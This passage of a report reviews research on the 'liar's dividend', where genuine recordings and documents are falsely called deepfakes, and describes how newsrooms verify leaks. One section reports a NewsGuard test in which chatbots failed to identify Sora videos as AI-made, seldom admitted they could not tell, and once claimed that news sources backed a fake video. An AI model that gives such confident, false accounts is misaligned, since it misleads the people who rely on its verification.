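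Viewers rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.18 among those who saw the real video without a warning and 1.29 among those who saw it with the false warning. It was −0.29 in a comparison group that watched a version with slot machine noise covering the confession. The confession therefore raised the average rating by about 2.5 points, and the false warning reduced that increase by a little over a third.

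A warning that only mentioned that deepfakes exist reduced the rating to 1.49, almost as much as the specific warning did. This supports the idea that a liar can benefit from raising general doubt without calling the evidence fake. But each group had only about 40 people, and the difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

The false warning seems to have worked less well in a later experiment, in which British participants watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. It lowered their belief that she had eaten meat from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.119). It also did little to persuade them that the video was fake.

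In both experiments, the warning was more persuasive when it was true. On the same scale from −3 to +3 for whether a video was fake, viewers who received a warning rated the bribery deepfake 1.88 and the real video 0.97. In the influencer experiment, the ratings were 0.76 for the deepfake and −0.39 for the real video. Without a warning, people rated the two bribery videos about equally likely to be fake. Perhaps the warning led viewers to look for flaws, and they found more in the deepfake. If so, victims of forgery currently have an advantage over liars, but they would lose it once forgeries no longer had visible flaws.

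In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed British participants a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a fictional politician as the driver in a hit-and-run. People who had read that the video was probably a deepfake still considered the politician's guilt more likely than people who had seen no video did. Since even a true warning did not cancel the video's effect, a liar can hardly expect a false deepfake claim to make viewers disregard a genuine video completely.

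### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments on false claims side by side. Changes in support are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Who called the evidence false | Evidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5 | The accused | Text | Silence | Support rose by 0.17 or 0.21 |
| Schiff and colleagues, Studies 1 and 4 | The accused | Video | Silence | No clear change in three tests, a rise of 0.14 in one |
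| Schiff and colleagues, Study 3 | The accused | Text | Apology | Support was 0.10 higher |
| Schiff and colleagues, Study 3 | The accused | Text | Plain denial | Support was 0.06 higher, possibly by chance |
| Grohmann and colleagues | The accused | Video | Apology | Leadership rating was 1.22 points higher |
| Hameleers and Marquart | A false fact-check | Video | No fact-check | Credibility fell, policy views did not change |
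| Clark and Lewandowsky | A false warning | Video | No warning | Belief in guilt fell clearly in one experiment, less clearly in another |

The American and German results for video are compatible because Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with a confession. If Dade Phelan would have received a leadership rating of 4.4 for staying silent, his deepfake claim gained him nothing and his apology lowered his rating by more than a point. If he would have received 3.0, the apology did not lower it and the whole gain came from the claim. The rating for silence would probably have been between these two figures, since older experiments on companies and job applicants also found that admitting deliberate wrongdoing can hurt those who admit it.

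The comparison group cannot explain why the advantage over an apology was so much larger in Germany than in Study 3. The type of scandal may be part of the reason. Apologizing for an offensive remark shows some respect for the people it offended, while a politician who apologizes for being drunk at work confirms that they were unfit to work. The German participants also rated qualities such as reliability, which drunkenness calls into question. Americans were asked whether they would vote for or donate to a politician whose party they might already oppose, and such answers are harder to change.

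Denials have weaker results against video than text partly because people start out less certain about text. In Study 5, fewer than half of readers believed the written story before anyone denied it. By Bayes' rule, a denial with the likelihood ratio of 0.53 from the earlier example lowers belief from 50% to just over a third, but from 95% only to about 91%. Denials could therefore have less effect on belief in video even if people took them equally seriously in both media.

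The wording of the denials may also help explain the gap between text and video. A story can be false and misleading just because a reporter was careless or hostile, but a video can't be a deepfake unless somebody made one, which probably seemed far-fetched to many people in 2021. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but because they changed the medium and the claim together, their results cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

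Who makes the claim probably matters too. People who dislike the accused may dismiss a denial without considering the evidence. A claim from a fact-checker or in an official-looking warning avoids that problem. But no experiment has attributed the same false claim about the same video to both an accused politician and a third party, so the size of the third party's advantage is unknown.

There is little evidence that false deepfake claims have become more effective over time. Study 4 repeated Study 1 almost two years later, by which time the share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. If greater awareness made such claims more believable, informational uncertainty should have benefited most, since it relies on general doubt. But it still had no clear effect on reactions to video. Only oppositional rallying did better, and Study 4 took place just after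 the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalty was probably stronger than usual.

Study 4 also used a different survey company, and 96% of its respondents passed both attention checks, compared with 44% in Study 1. Oppositional rallying could have done better simply because more people read the politician's reply.

Grohmann and colleagues collected their data later, but their experiment differs from the American ones in too many other ways to isolate the effect of time. They suggest that the American videos were also hard to discredit because respondents found half of them somewhat familiar. People tend to believe things they have seen before. A politician may therefore have a better chance of disowning a new recording than one that has circulated for years, especially if the denial comes before most people have seen the recording.

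Schiff and colleagues collected all their data before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Clark and Lewandowsky registered the plan for their latest experiment in September 2024. AI-made video has improved greatly since then, and people have seen much more of it, so a false claim today could work better than in any of these experiments, or worse if people have since seen several politicians caught making the same excuse. None of the experiments tested a second false claim by the same person.

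The experiments may also overstate how much a false deepfake claim helps a politician outside the study. Respondents saw the scandal and the reply within minutes, but a real denial may come days later and reach only some of the people who heard the story. Respondents also saw no news logo, while a real viewer might know that a trusted broadcaster had checked the clip. For ethical reasons, Schiff and colleagues used politicians who had left office. A politician with devoted followers might gain more from a false claim, although people with firm opinions can be harder to persuade.

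### Recordings without pictures, and documents

Many real disputes, including those over Jim Fouts, Mubarak Ardol and Palanivel Thiagarajan, were about audio recordings. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an accused person falsely calls such a recording AI-made. The results for video may be a poor guide to audio, because listeners have no face or lip movements to check and may know that programs can clone a voice from a short sample. Schiff and colleagues mention one earlier study in which fake audio was slightly more believable than fake video, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the study used forgeries rather than genuine recordings that somebody disowned.

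*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) uses an online game to study how well people recognize genuine speech. Players hear English clips, about half of them genuine, and decide whether each is real. But nobody in the game is accused of anything or denies having spoken. The players also have good reason to expect many fakes, whereas a voter who hears a leaked recording does not know how common forgeries are.

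Experiments on leaked documents are missing too. The text experiments come closest, but their readers saw an account of what a politician had said aloud, which the politician then called false. A leaked email is itself the evidence. It may contain names, dates and details that an outsider could not easily invent, and other people may have received it. Readers who doubt an unsourced news story might still believe such an email, so the dividend of about 0.2 standard deviations for written stories is not a reliable estimate for leaked documents.

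## Experiments and surveys on general doubt about real evidence

People sometimes doubt genuine footage before anyone shown in it has called it fake. In early 2019, many people in Gabon suspected that a video of their president, Ali Bongo, was a deepfake. A week after the video appeared, soldiers attempted a coup and cited it as one of their reasons, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*. Forensic analysis later found no sign of manipulation. The soldiers might have acted without the video, but they evidently expected people to find the suspicion reasonable.

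Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) mention two American examples in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake, although Trump had posted it himself. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of making a deepfake of cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

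If many people already doubt real evidence, a liar has fewer people left to persuade. Researchers have tested for this doubt by telling people about deepfakes and then showing them genuine material.

### Warnings that fakes exist

Ternovski and colleagues ran two online experiments with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some people in each group saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not say that this clip was fake.

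The warning raised people's belief that they were watching a deepfake by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale when the video was a deepfake and by 0.73 points when it was real. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but the warning didn't help people tell the deepfake from the real video.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched genuine footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points. The conditions favored doubt because the clip contradicted what viewers knew about Romney's party. A politician who denied a genuine recording of an out-of-character remark would have the same advantage.

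Ternovski and colleagues may not have measured general doubt. Their warning appeared directly above one video and began with "WARNING" in capitals, so a sensible viewer could have taken it as a hint about that video in particular.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the warning was less directly tied to the evidence. The researchers surveyed 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin. A second group watched a similar video about making art with AI, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made, and said whether they thought each event had happened.

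In the Canadian experiment, the video about fake news raised the odds that people would call an item false by 16%, and the effect was similar for genuine and fake items. Someone who would otherwise have rejected half of the items would reject about 54% of them. The effect was roughly 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 for the real videos in the American experiments. Even this small effect is uncertain, because a second analysis, which scored each person's overall tendency to say "fake", found no clear difference between the groups (p = 0.117). News stories about deepfakes usually reach people long before they see a disputed recording. The Canadian result is therefore probably the better guide to the effect of a single exposure to such coverage, though these experiments can't show the effect of years of it.

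Tulin and colleagues also found that people unfamiliar with generative AI had 33% higher odds of calling news false than people who knew about it, a difference larger than the effect of the video. This difference may reflect age or education, but it fits research cited in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, in which people with little confidence in their ability to use AI were more cynical. Vague awareness of AI fakes may therefore cause more doubt than real knowledge does.

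A British experiment published in 2020 offers some support for that idea. Ternovski and colleagues cite its conclusion that deepfakes increase uncertainty. In the experiment, 2,005 people watched a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Among those who saw a short version that didn't reveal the fake, 35% to 37% were unsure whether Obama had ever used the insult. Among those who saw the full video, which revealed the comedian behind it and warned about deepfakes, 28% were unsure. So a warning that explains a particular fake can reduce uncertainty, although the experiment had no group that saw a genuine video. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

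Labels can also lower confidence in written material. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment on a probability sample of British adults. Half of the participants read an article labeled as AI-generated, and the rest read it without a label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. AI-written text can be accurate, so these readers were inferring unreliability from the article's origin. A company might benefit from the same inference if it persuaded people that a leaked memo was AI-written.

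Poor picture quality can also make genuine recordings less credible. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which Americans watched an educational video about viruses. Those who saw it with a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over the original found it less credible than those who saw the clean version. The distortions hardly affected how much viewers learned, which suggests that people can take in a recording's content while trusting it less. Leaked footage is often blurred, compressed or filmed from across a room, so viewers may trust it less too.

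### How well people tell real from fake

This doubt would matter less if people could settle it by looking or listening closely. How well they do depends heavily on the material.

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory with silent videos of celebrities and no time limit. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) reports on a British experiment in which people had to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung took a quiz with three pairs of pictures and said, for each pair, whether AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither. Spearing and colleagues cite earlier research on voices with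 a standard accent.

| Material | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent celebrity videos (Arisoy and colleagues) | About 80% | 50% |
| One deepfake among five videos (Hedrih) | 21.6% | 20% |
| News headlines with pictures (Tulin and colleagues) | About 53%, converted from an accuracy score | 50% |
| Pairs of pictures (Campante and colleagues) | 28% | 25% |
| Speech in a standard accent (cited by Spearing and colleagues) | About 70% | 50% |

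The highest figure, 80%, is probably out of date. The deepfakes came mostly from Celeb-DF, a collection of older face swaps, and the participants were concentrating on the task. Even so, they accepted 27% of the manipulated clips as real, and 32% of those that showed people they knew well. They did much better with human look-alikes, identifying them 95% of the time. The figure for speech may also be too high for today's voice clones and for unfamiliar accents. In their own experiment, Spearing and colleagues found that British participants were less likely to think a video was fake when the AI-made speaker had an Indian accent rather than a British one.

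Poor detection helps both forgers and people who disown genuine recordings. In the British experiment that Hedrih describes, people who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. Real footage contains odd shadows, jerky movements and compression errors, so a politician who tells supporters to look closely at a genuine clip can expect some of them to notice something that seems unusual.

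People also seem to be slightly better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, according to a 2025 meta-analysis cited by Tulin and colleagues. The studies covered news in general, not AI, but the pattern helps anyone who wants to make a true story look doubtful.

### What people say about their own ability

Research is mixed on whether people know how well they can detect deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of experiments, cites a study in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos but overestimated their ability to do so. The police officer in Pennsylvania also overestimated this ability, with serious consequences.

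The German newspaper readers were more modest. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took part, most of them subscribers. About half took the quiz on AI pictures and rated its difficulty at 4.7 on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 6 (very hard). The rest took a quiz on current affairs and rated it at 1.5. In the AI quiz, 36% of readers got all three answers wrong and only 2% got all three right. Those who did worse tended to find it harder, which means many of them had a fair idea of how they had done, although they may have seen the answers before rating the difficulty.

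Campante and colleagues also asked readers how problematic they found it that "it is easy and deceptively realistic to create and spread disinformation". The average answer was 5.6 out of 6. The question presupposes that realistic fakes are easy to make and asks only how bad this is, so someone who had never doubted a picture could sincerely answer 6. The respondents also read a serious newspaper and probably follow news about AI more closely than most Germans.

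The same slides mention an awareness campaign by the Columbia Journalism Review, which reported that 76% of American news users failed to spot AI-generated images. Such figures depend heavily on which images are shown, and people running a campaign meant to alarm the public have a reason to choose difficult ones. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people make this mistake in daily life.

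### Content that sticks after people learn it is fake

Experiments suggest that a video often still influences how people judge the accused, even after they accept the claim that it is fake.

In their experiments with the bribed official and the vegan influencer, Clark and Lewandowsky mainly tested true warnings about deepfakes. Viewers also explained their ratings of guilt. The table shows the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and cited the video's contents as at least part of their reason.

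| Viewers | Experiment 1 (bribe) | Experiment 2 (bribe) | Experiment 3 (meat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the deepfake without a warning | Not tested | 86% | 88% |
| Saw the deepfake after a warning that it was fake | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Saw a deepfake after a warning and agreed that it was fake | 54% | 45% | 50% |
| Saw a version with the confession obscured | 12% | 10% | Not tested |

The third row is the most surprising. About half of the people who had accepted that the confession was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. (In Experiment 2, this row also includes people who had received only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

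One possible explanation is that the official and the influencer were fictional, and viewers knew almost nothing about them apart from the video. Some may have assumed that the story was about a guilty man and that the deepfake was a way of telling it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this story within a story may have confused people. In a real scandal, voters would know other things about the accused, which could make a discredited video matter less, though they might also have heard rumors that the video seemed to confirm.

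Spearing and colleagues ran two experiments about a hit-and-run, with 1,250 participants each. In the second, they also tried to discredit the supposed witness. Some participants heard a voice-over that described her as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, while others heard one that presented her as a respected doctor. Compared with the doctor voice-over and no deepfake warning, the discrediting voice-over and a warning together reduced the video's effect on perceived guilt by only about half.

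They suggest that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event. The hit-and-run had a victim and a missing driver, and the warning removed the only suspect without providing another. If so, a denial should work better when it comes with another account of what happened, which an innocent person is more likely to have.

Participants who received the warning also thought the voice-over was less reliable, though nobody had called it fake. Falsely claiming that one recording is fake might similarly make people doubt the genuine documents published alongside it.

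### Fake scandals and fact-checks

A video can hurt someone in ways other than making viewers judge them guilty. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians either a real video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, or one of three misleading versions, including a deepfake. Viewers did not find the deepfake very credible, but it still gave them a false belief and lowered their opinion of her.

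Researchers disagree about how much of this damage a fact-check can repair. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), a study with 2,085 participants, tested fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos considerably damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether the forger had used AI or simpler editing. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

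Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues that found the opposite. They recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and published the study in Communication Research in 2026. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathize with the rioters who had entered the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not improve their opinions of either politician.

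Differences between the videos may explain much of this disagreement. The Pelosi and Buma speeches were so out of character that most viewers doubted them from the start, so a fact-check could do little to reduce belief. Something other than belief must have hurt the two politicians, such as an unpleasant association between the face and the words. The scandals in Dan's experiment were probably easier to believe. If viewers disliked the politician because they thought he or she had taken money, learning that this never happened would remove their reason.

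The fact-checks may have differed too. Petrova describes those in the Hameleers experiment as point-by-point refutations of what the politicians seemed to say. Refuting a speech about immigrants does not help the politician who supposedly gave it unless readers also learn that he never gave it. Since the fact-checks made the videos less believable, they must have given readers some indication that the speeches were fake, but perhaps not as the main message.

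Thorough corrections of deepfakes can work. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports an experiment with 443 participants in which homemade deepfakes planted false memories of political scandals and in some cases lowered voting intentions by up to 20%. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories once they had explained the deception, though few real audiences get such an explanation from the person who made the fake. Unlike Dan, they found that video was not consistently more harmful than text, so it is unclear how much the damage depends on seeing the politician.

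The damage to Pelosi and Buma had also largely faded by the end of the week without any correction. Such short-lived damage matters much more to a politician who faces a vote tomorrow than to one who faces a vote next year.

### What this means for a false denial

These experiments mostly used forged evidence and told people it was forged, whereas a liar has to convince people that real evidence is forged. Even a liar who succeeds may not be cleared, if half of an audience can hold a confession against someone after accepting that it is fake.

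Clark and Lewandowsky's false warnings about real videos give a more direct estimate. With a warning, 66% of viewers still judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 90% without one. For the influencer, the figures were 79% with a warning and 83% without. A denial from the accused might sway viewers less than these warnings did, except among loyal supporters, whom the fictional characters did not have.

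The same results suggest that people who have been framed may struggle to clear their names. A politician who truthfully calls a video confession fake, and convinces everyone, may still look guilty to many of them. Because discredited video keeps influencing people even after they stop believing it is real, it limits how much a denial can help both liars and innocent people.

### Distrust in general and disbelief in one item

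Falling trust in news or video could be a misleading measure of how many people would accept a false denial, as the German experiment shows. The AI quiz lowered readers' trust in every news source they were asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. The overall fall was 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 results and 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025). Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 points on a scale where the average was 2.9 out of 3.

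Yet over the next three days, the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% compared with the other group's, and after five months about a third fewer of them had canceled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper loses less reliability than its rivals and so becomes more valuable. Someone can therefore trust the news less and still turn to a newspaper they know to find out whether something happened.

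People can also doubt a particular item without much general distrust. The viewers who rejected Romney's speech had a specific reason for suspicion, because Republicans rarely say such things. A survey of the liar's dividend should therefore ask about one genuine recording instead of the news in general. It should also ask separately what people think of the person in it, since viewers of the Pelosi deepfake thought less of her even though they disbelieved the video.

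## What the evidence means for accountability journalism

A news organization's best protection against a false denial is evidence about the particular recording in dispute. Reporters should gather most of it before they publish, because the accused may call the recording fake within hours, and by then the source may have deleted the original file or stopped answering messages. Checking the recording also sometimes reveals a forgery, which protects the person it seems to incriminate.

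### Authenticating a leaked recording

In March 2025, someone leaked a recording of Sheikh Hasina, who was prime minister of Bangladesh until she fled to India in August 2024. In it, she told an official that she had authorized her security forces to "use lethal weapons" against protesters. UN investigators say up to 1,400 people died in the unrest. BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations unit, checked the recording and described its work in *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests*.

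Reporters usually start with the chain of custody, a record of who has held a file and what they did with it. The BBC reported that a government monitoring agency had recorded many of Hasina's calls, including this one. A source with knowledge of the leaked audio said she made the call from her residence in Dhaka on July 18, 2024. The agency's monitoring explains why a recording existed, and a forger may find it hard to provide such an explanation. But the chain of custody had a gap, because it was unclear who had leaked the audio.

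Reporters can at least prove that they have not altered a file since receiving it. Poynter (2026) explains how to do this with a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file. Changing a single pixel of a photograph or a tiny part of a sound file produces a different code, so a newsroom can compute the hash on the day the file arrives and later check that it still matches. The hash does not show that the file was genuine when it arrived.

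Next, reporters should ask for the original file. The BBC probably didn't have it. Earshot, a group of audio forensics experts who examined the recording, concluded that someone had probably recorded the call in a room as it played on a speaker. This is a common problem. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a supposed WhatsApp conversation of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales that analysts received only as a recording of the audio playing on another device. Each re-recording removes technical details that could help an examiner.

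Independent witnesses can make up for a missing original recording, and the best are people who took part in the conversation. The BBC didn't identify the official on the call or report that he or she had confirmed it. It did have evidence from Bangladesh's police, who had matched the voice to known audio of Hasina. That is weaker evidence, partly because the police then answered to the government that had replaced her, so the BBC was right to get a second opinion.

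Dates and documents can also support a recording. Police documents seen by the BBC showed that officers used military-grade rifles across Dhaka in the days after the call, as one would expect if Hasina had just given the order. However, the leak came almost eight months later, so a forger could have written a script to fit events that were already public. A match between a recording and later reporting is much stronger evidence when the matching detail became public only after the leak.

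Acoustic analysis comes after these steps. Earshot found a faint hum from the electricity supply throughout the recording. Recording devices often pick up this hum, and because its frequency is nearly constant, a cut usually makes it jump. An unbroken hum is a sign that nobody has edited the recording. But if the hum came from a room where someone played the call through a speaker and recorded it again, it shows only that nobody cut the second recording. Someone could have edited the call before replaying it.

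Earshot's other findings help with that problem. The background noise level was consistent, and the rhythm, intonation and breathing in Hasina's speech showed no signs of synthesis. Earshot found no evidence of editing and thought AI was highly unlikely to have made the speech. An exceptionally good clone could perhaps have fooled both Earshot and the police, so their findings are not fully independent. The police documents and the agency's practice of recording Hasina's calls would still count against a forgery.

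Hasina's party, the Awami League, said it could not confirm whether the recording was authentic and denied that it showed any "unlawful intention". Like the lawyer for Paul Ingrassia, the White House nominee, the party disputed what the evidence meant without saying whether it was real. According to GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, a tribunal has since sentenced Hasina over the killings. The BBC's verification covers only this call. Many other clips of Hasina's calls have appeared online unverified, and someone could easily add a fake one.

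Newsrooms should use detectors last, because their scores are hard to interpret without the other evidence. DW's *Audio of JD Vance criticizing Elon Musk real?* (2025) tested the clip that Vice President JD Vance's office had called fake. One detector put the chance that AI had made it at 47%, which is too close to even to be much use on its own. Another put it at 81%, and a platform that combines several tools put it at more than 90%.

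DW had better reasons for its verdict of "likely fake". It traced the earliest version to a TikTok post from March 23, 2025, and one of the first copies misspelled Vance's name as "Vence". Hany Farid, the forensics expert, found the best available copy and concluded that the cadence and intonation were unlike Vance's. The poor sound also made him suspicious, since forgers often degrade audio to hide their work. Poor sound is a less useful clue when the audio is supposed to be a leak, because a phone hidden in a pocket also makes a poor recording.

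### Messages, emails and documents

A text message has no voice or room acoustics to test, and anyone can type one, so reporters depend more on the people and computer systems that handled it. The Star reports that in the Ingrassia case, one participant showed Politico the entire chat and a second confirmed that the phone number was Ingrassia's. An entire chat is harder to fake than one screenshot, and it lets reporters check a complaint that someone took the words out of context.

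Reporters can also check who is sending them messages. Anna Bower of Lawfare, a legal news site, received messages from someone who claimed to be Lindsey Halligan, a federal prosecutor. Bower suspected a hoax. The two had met once, years before, so Bower asked when they had met and who else had been with Halligan. The sender answered correctly, and Bower then checked the phone number with another source. Even someone who could imitate Halligan's writing style perfectly would have needed to know about the meeting to answer the question.

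Emails can provide stronger evidence because many mail systems add a cryptographic signature to the messages they send. Anyone with the original can use the signature to check that nobody has changed the signed parts. ProPublica notes that an ordinary forwarded copy can't be checked this way, because forwarding strips out the headers that hold the signature. A source can preserve them by forwarding the email as an attachment.

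Bloomberg used such signatures to examine thousands of emails to and from the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025), fewer than 1% of the recorded results for each type of check were failures, and a manual review of these found no foul play. Reporters could not recheck many older messages this way because the signatures were not yet common. For those, they relied on interviews and public information, and checked whether the headers matched the practices of the time.

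Bloomberg News (2025) reports that it strongly authenticated a portion of the emails, found no meaningful evidence of fakery in the collection, and found that someone had deleted some messages. Genuine emails can still mislead if the leaker removed others that explain them. A valid signature also doesn't prove who typed a message, since an assistant or a hacker might have used the account.

Most leaked memos and reports have no signature, and a convincing layout is now very weak evidence that a document is authentic. To verify one, reporters need someone who received it at the time, a second copy from an unconnected source, or a detail in it that they can confirm elsewhere.

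### What chatbots, watermarks and labels can do

Many people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how well this works using 20 false videos made with OpenAI's Sora. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report removing the visible watermark with a free tool, asking three chatbots whether each video was real and whether AI had made it, and then repeating the test with the watermark in place. The table shows how often each chatbot failed to identify the videos as AI-made, counting refusals to answer as failures.

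| Chatbot | Without the watermark | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots rarely disclosed that they could not do the task. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. In one case, answers from ChatGPT and Gemini stated that news sources supported a Sora-generated video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old.

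NewsGuard tested the chatbots only on fakes, so its results do not show how often they would call a genuine video AI-made. That is the error that helps a liar, and it seems to have happened when Venezuela's communications minister cited Gemini about the American boat strike. But the results put a limit on how much a chatbot can help someone defend a genuine video. Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that a video is real, and Gemini does not flag it. Even if Gemini never wrongly flagged a real video, the lack of a flag would multiply the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3, and raise the viewer's confidence to 84%. With Grok, it would rise to 81%.

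Labels attached to the file should work better, but platforms often remove them. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora in October 2025. The video carried Content Credentials, a provenance record stating that AI had generated it. All eight social media platforms they uploaded it to removed the record. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open.

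The test used one video and took place more than a year ago, so its result may not hold for the same platforms today. If platforms treat genuine footage the same way, though, reporters can't tell much from a missing record about whether a clip downloaded from social media is real. They should ask whoever filmed a video to send them the file directly.

OpenAI said in May 2026 that it was adding Google's invisible SynthID watermark to its images because the watermark can survive changes, such as screenshots, that destroy other records. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks images, audio files and PDFs for these signals. The tool detects only content from OpenAI's own products, so a negative result doesn't rule out that another company's program made the file.

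A positive result is far more useful. In November 2026, an image of a supposed Homeland Security Investigations memo about iPhones went viral. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) reports that four detectors judged it very likely AI-generated and that the SynthID check indicated someone had "made or edited" it with OpenAI's tools. But editing can also leave this mark, so a genuine document might carry it. A source might use AI to sharpen a photograph of a real memo, or a dishonest company could deliberately run a real document through an AI editor and circulate the marked copy.

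Human experts catch some of these errors. WITNESS, a human rights organization, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers with forensic specialists. In one Georgian court case, a detector flagged a genuine video of protesters because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it. The experts recognized these as ordinary edits. In the Morales case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the recording's speech rhythms and grammar and helped confirm that it was authentic.

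The experts have limits too. Wojciak and anlen, both of WITNESS, write that detectors did worse with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects, which were missing from their training data. Experts who did not know the local language had no good way to spot a detector's mistakes. Comparing voices, which can also catch a human impersonator, takes more work. To test a recording attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team made an AI clone of his voice and compared it with the recording. Few newsrooms could do that, and it requires plenty of authentic speech from the person being cloned.

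WITNESS (2026) said in May that about one-third of the cases people submit to the Force involve authentic media that someone has called AI-made. In one case from Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate said that a recording of their own campaign speech had been doctored. The figure is the best available sign that forensic specialists see such false claims regularly. It doesn't show how often guilty people make them, because journalists submit the files they find hardest to judge, and the count includes viewers' honest mistakes.

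The base rate of fakes is just as hard to infer from fact-checkers' work. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its *What’s the harm?* (2026). But fact-checkers choose items that look false or are spreading fast, so that share can't be used as the probability that a leaked recording of a politician is AI-made.

### A forged leak about food delivery

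In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food-delivery company of cheating its customers and drivers. The worst allegation was that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who seemed likely to accept bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X.

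In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter, describes writing to the supposed whistleblower. The source answered within nine minutes but refused to give a name, offering a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge instead. The next day the source sent an 18-page document marked "Confidential" and supposedly written by a behavioral economics group at Uber.

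The document contained charts and formulas, and Newton at first believed it because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that parts of it were nonsense. It also supported every claim in the Reddit post, even though evading regulators had no place in a technical paper on a scoring system. By the end, it proposed using drivers' phone microphones to listen for crying. The source told Newton other reporters had the document too, and asked when he would publish.

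Newton asked for current or former colleagues who could help explain the document, but the source suggested none. Newton then ran the badge image through Gemini, which can detect the SynthID watermark in images from Google's own tools. Gemini reported that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When Newton demanded a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source replied "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted the account. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also pointed out mistakes in the document, explaining that such companies write up narrow experiments and do not set out sinister plans in one paper.

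Finding the watermark was partly luck, because the forger could have used a program that doesn't add one. Asking for colleagues and showing the document to an engineer would have worked without it. Demanding a name is a less reliable test, since a real whistleblower might also have refused and left.

By then, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, had publicly condemned the practices described in the post and said he would fire anyone who thought they were acceptable (Fortune, 2026). Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, the company's head of corporate affairs, said in Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) that DoorDash wanted people discussing the post to know it was not about the company. Uber Eats also denied that the post described its business.

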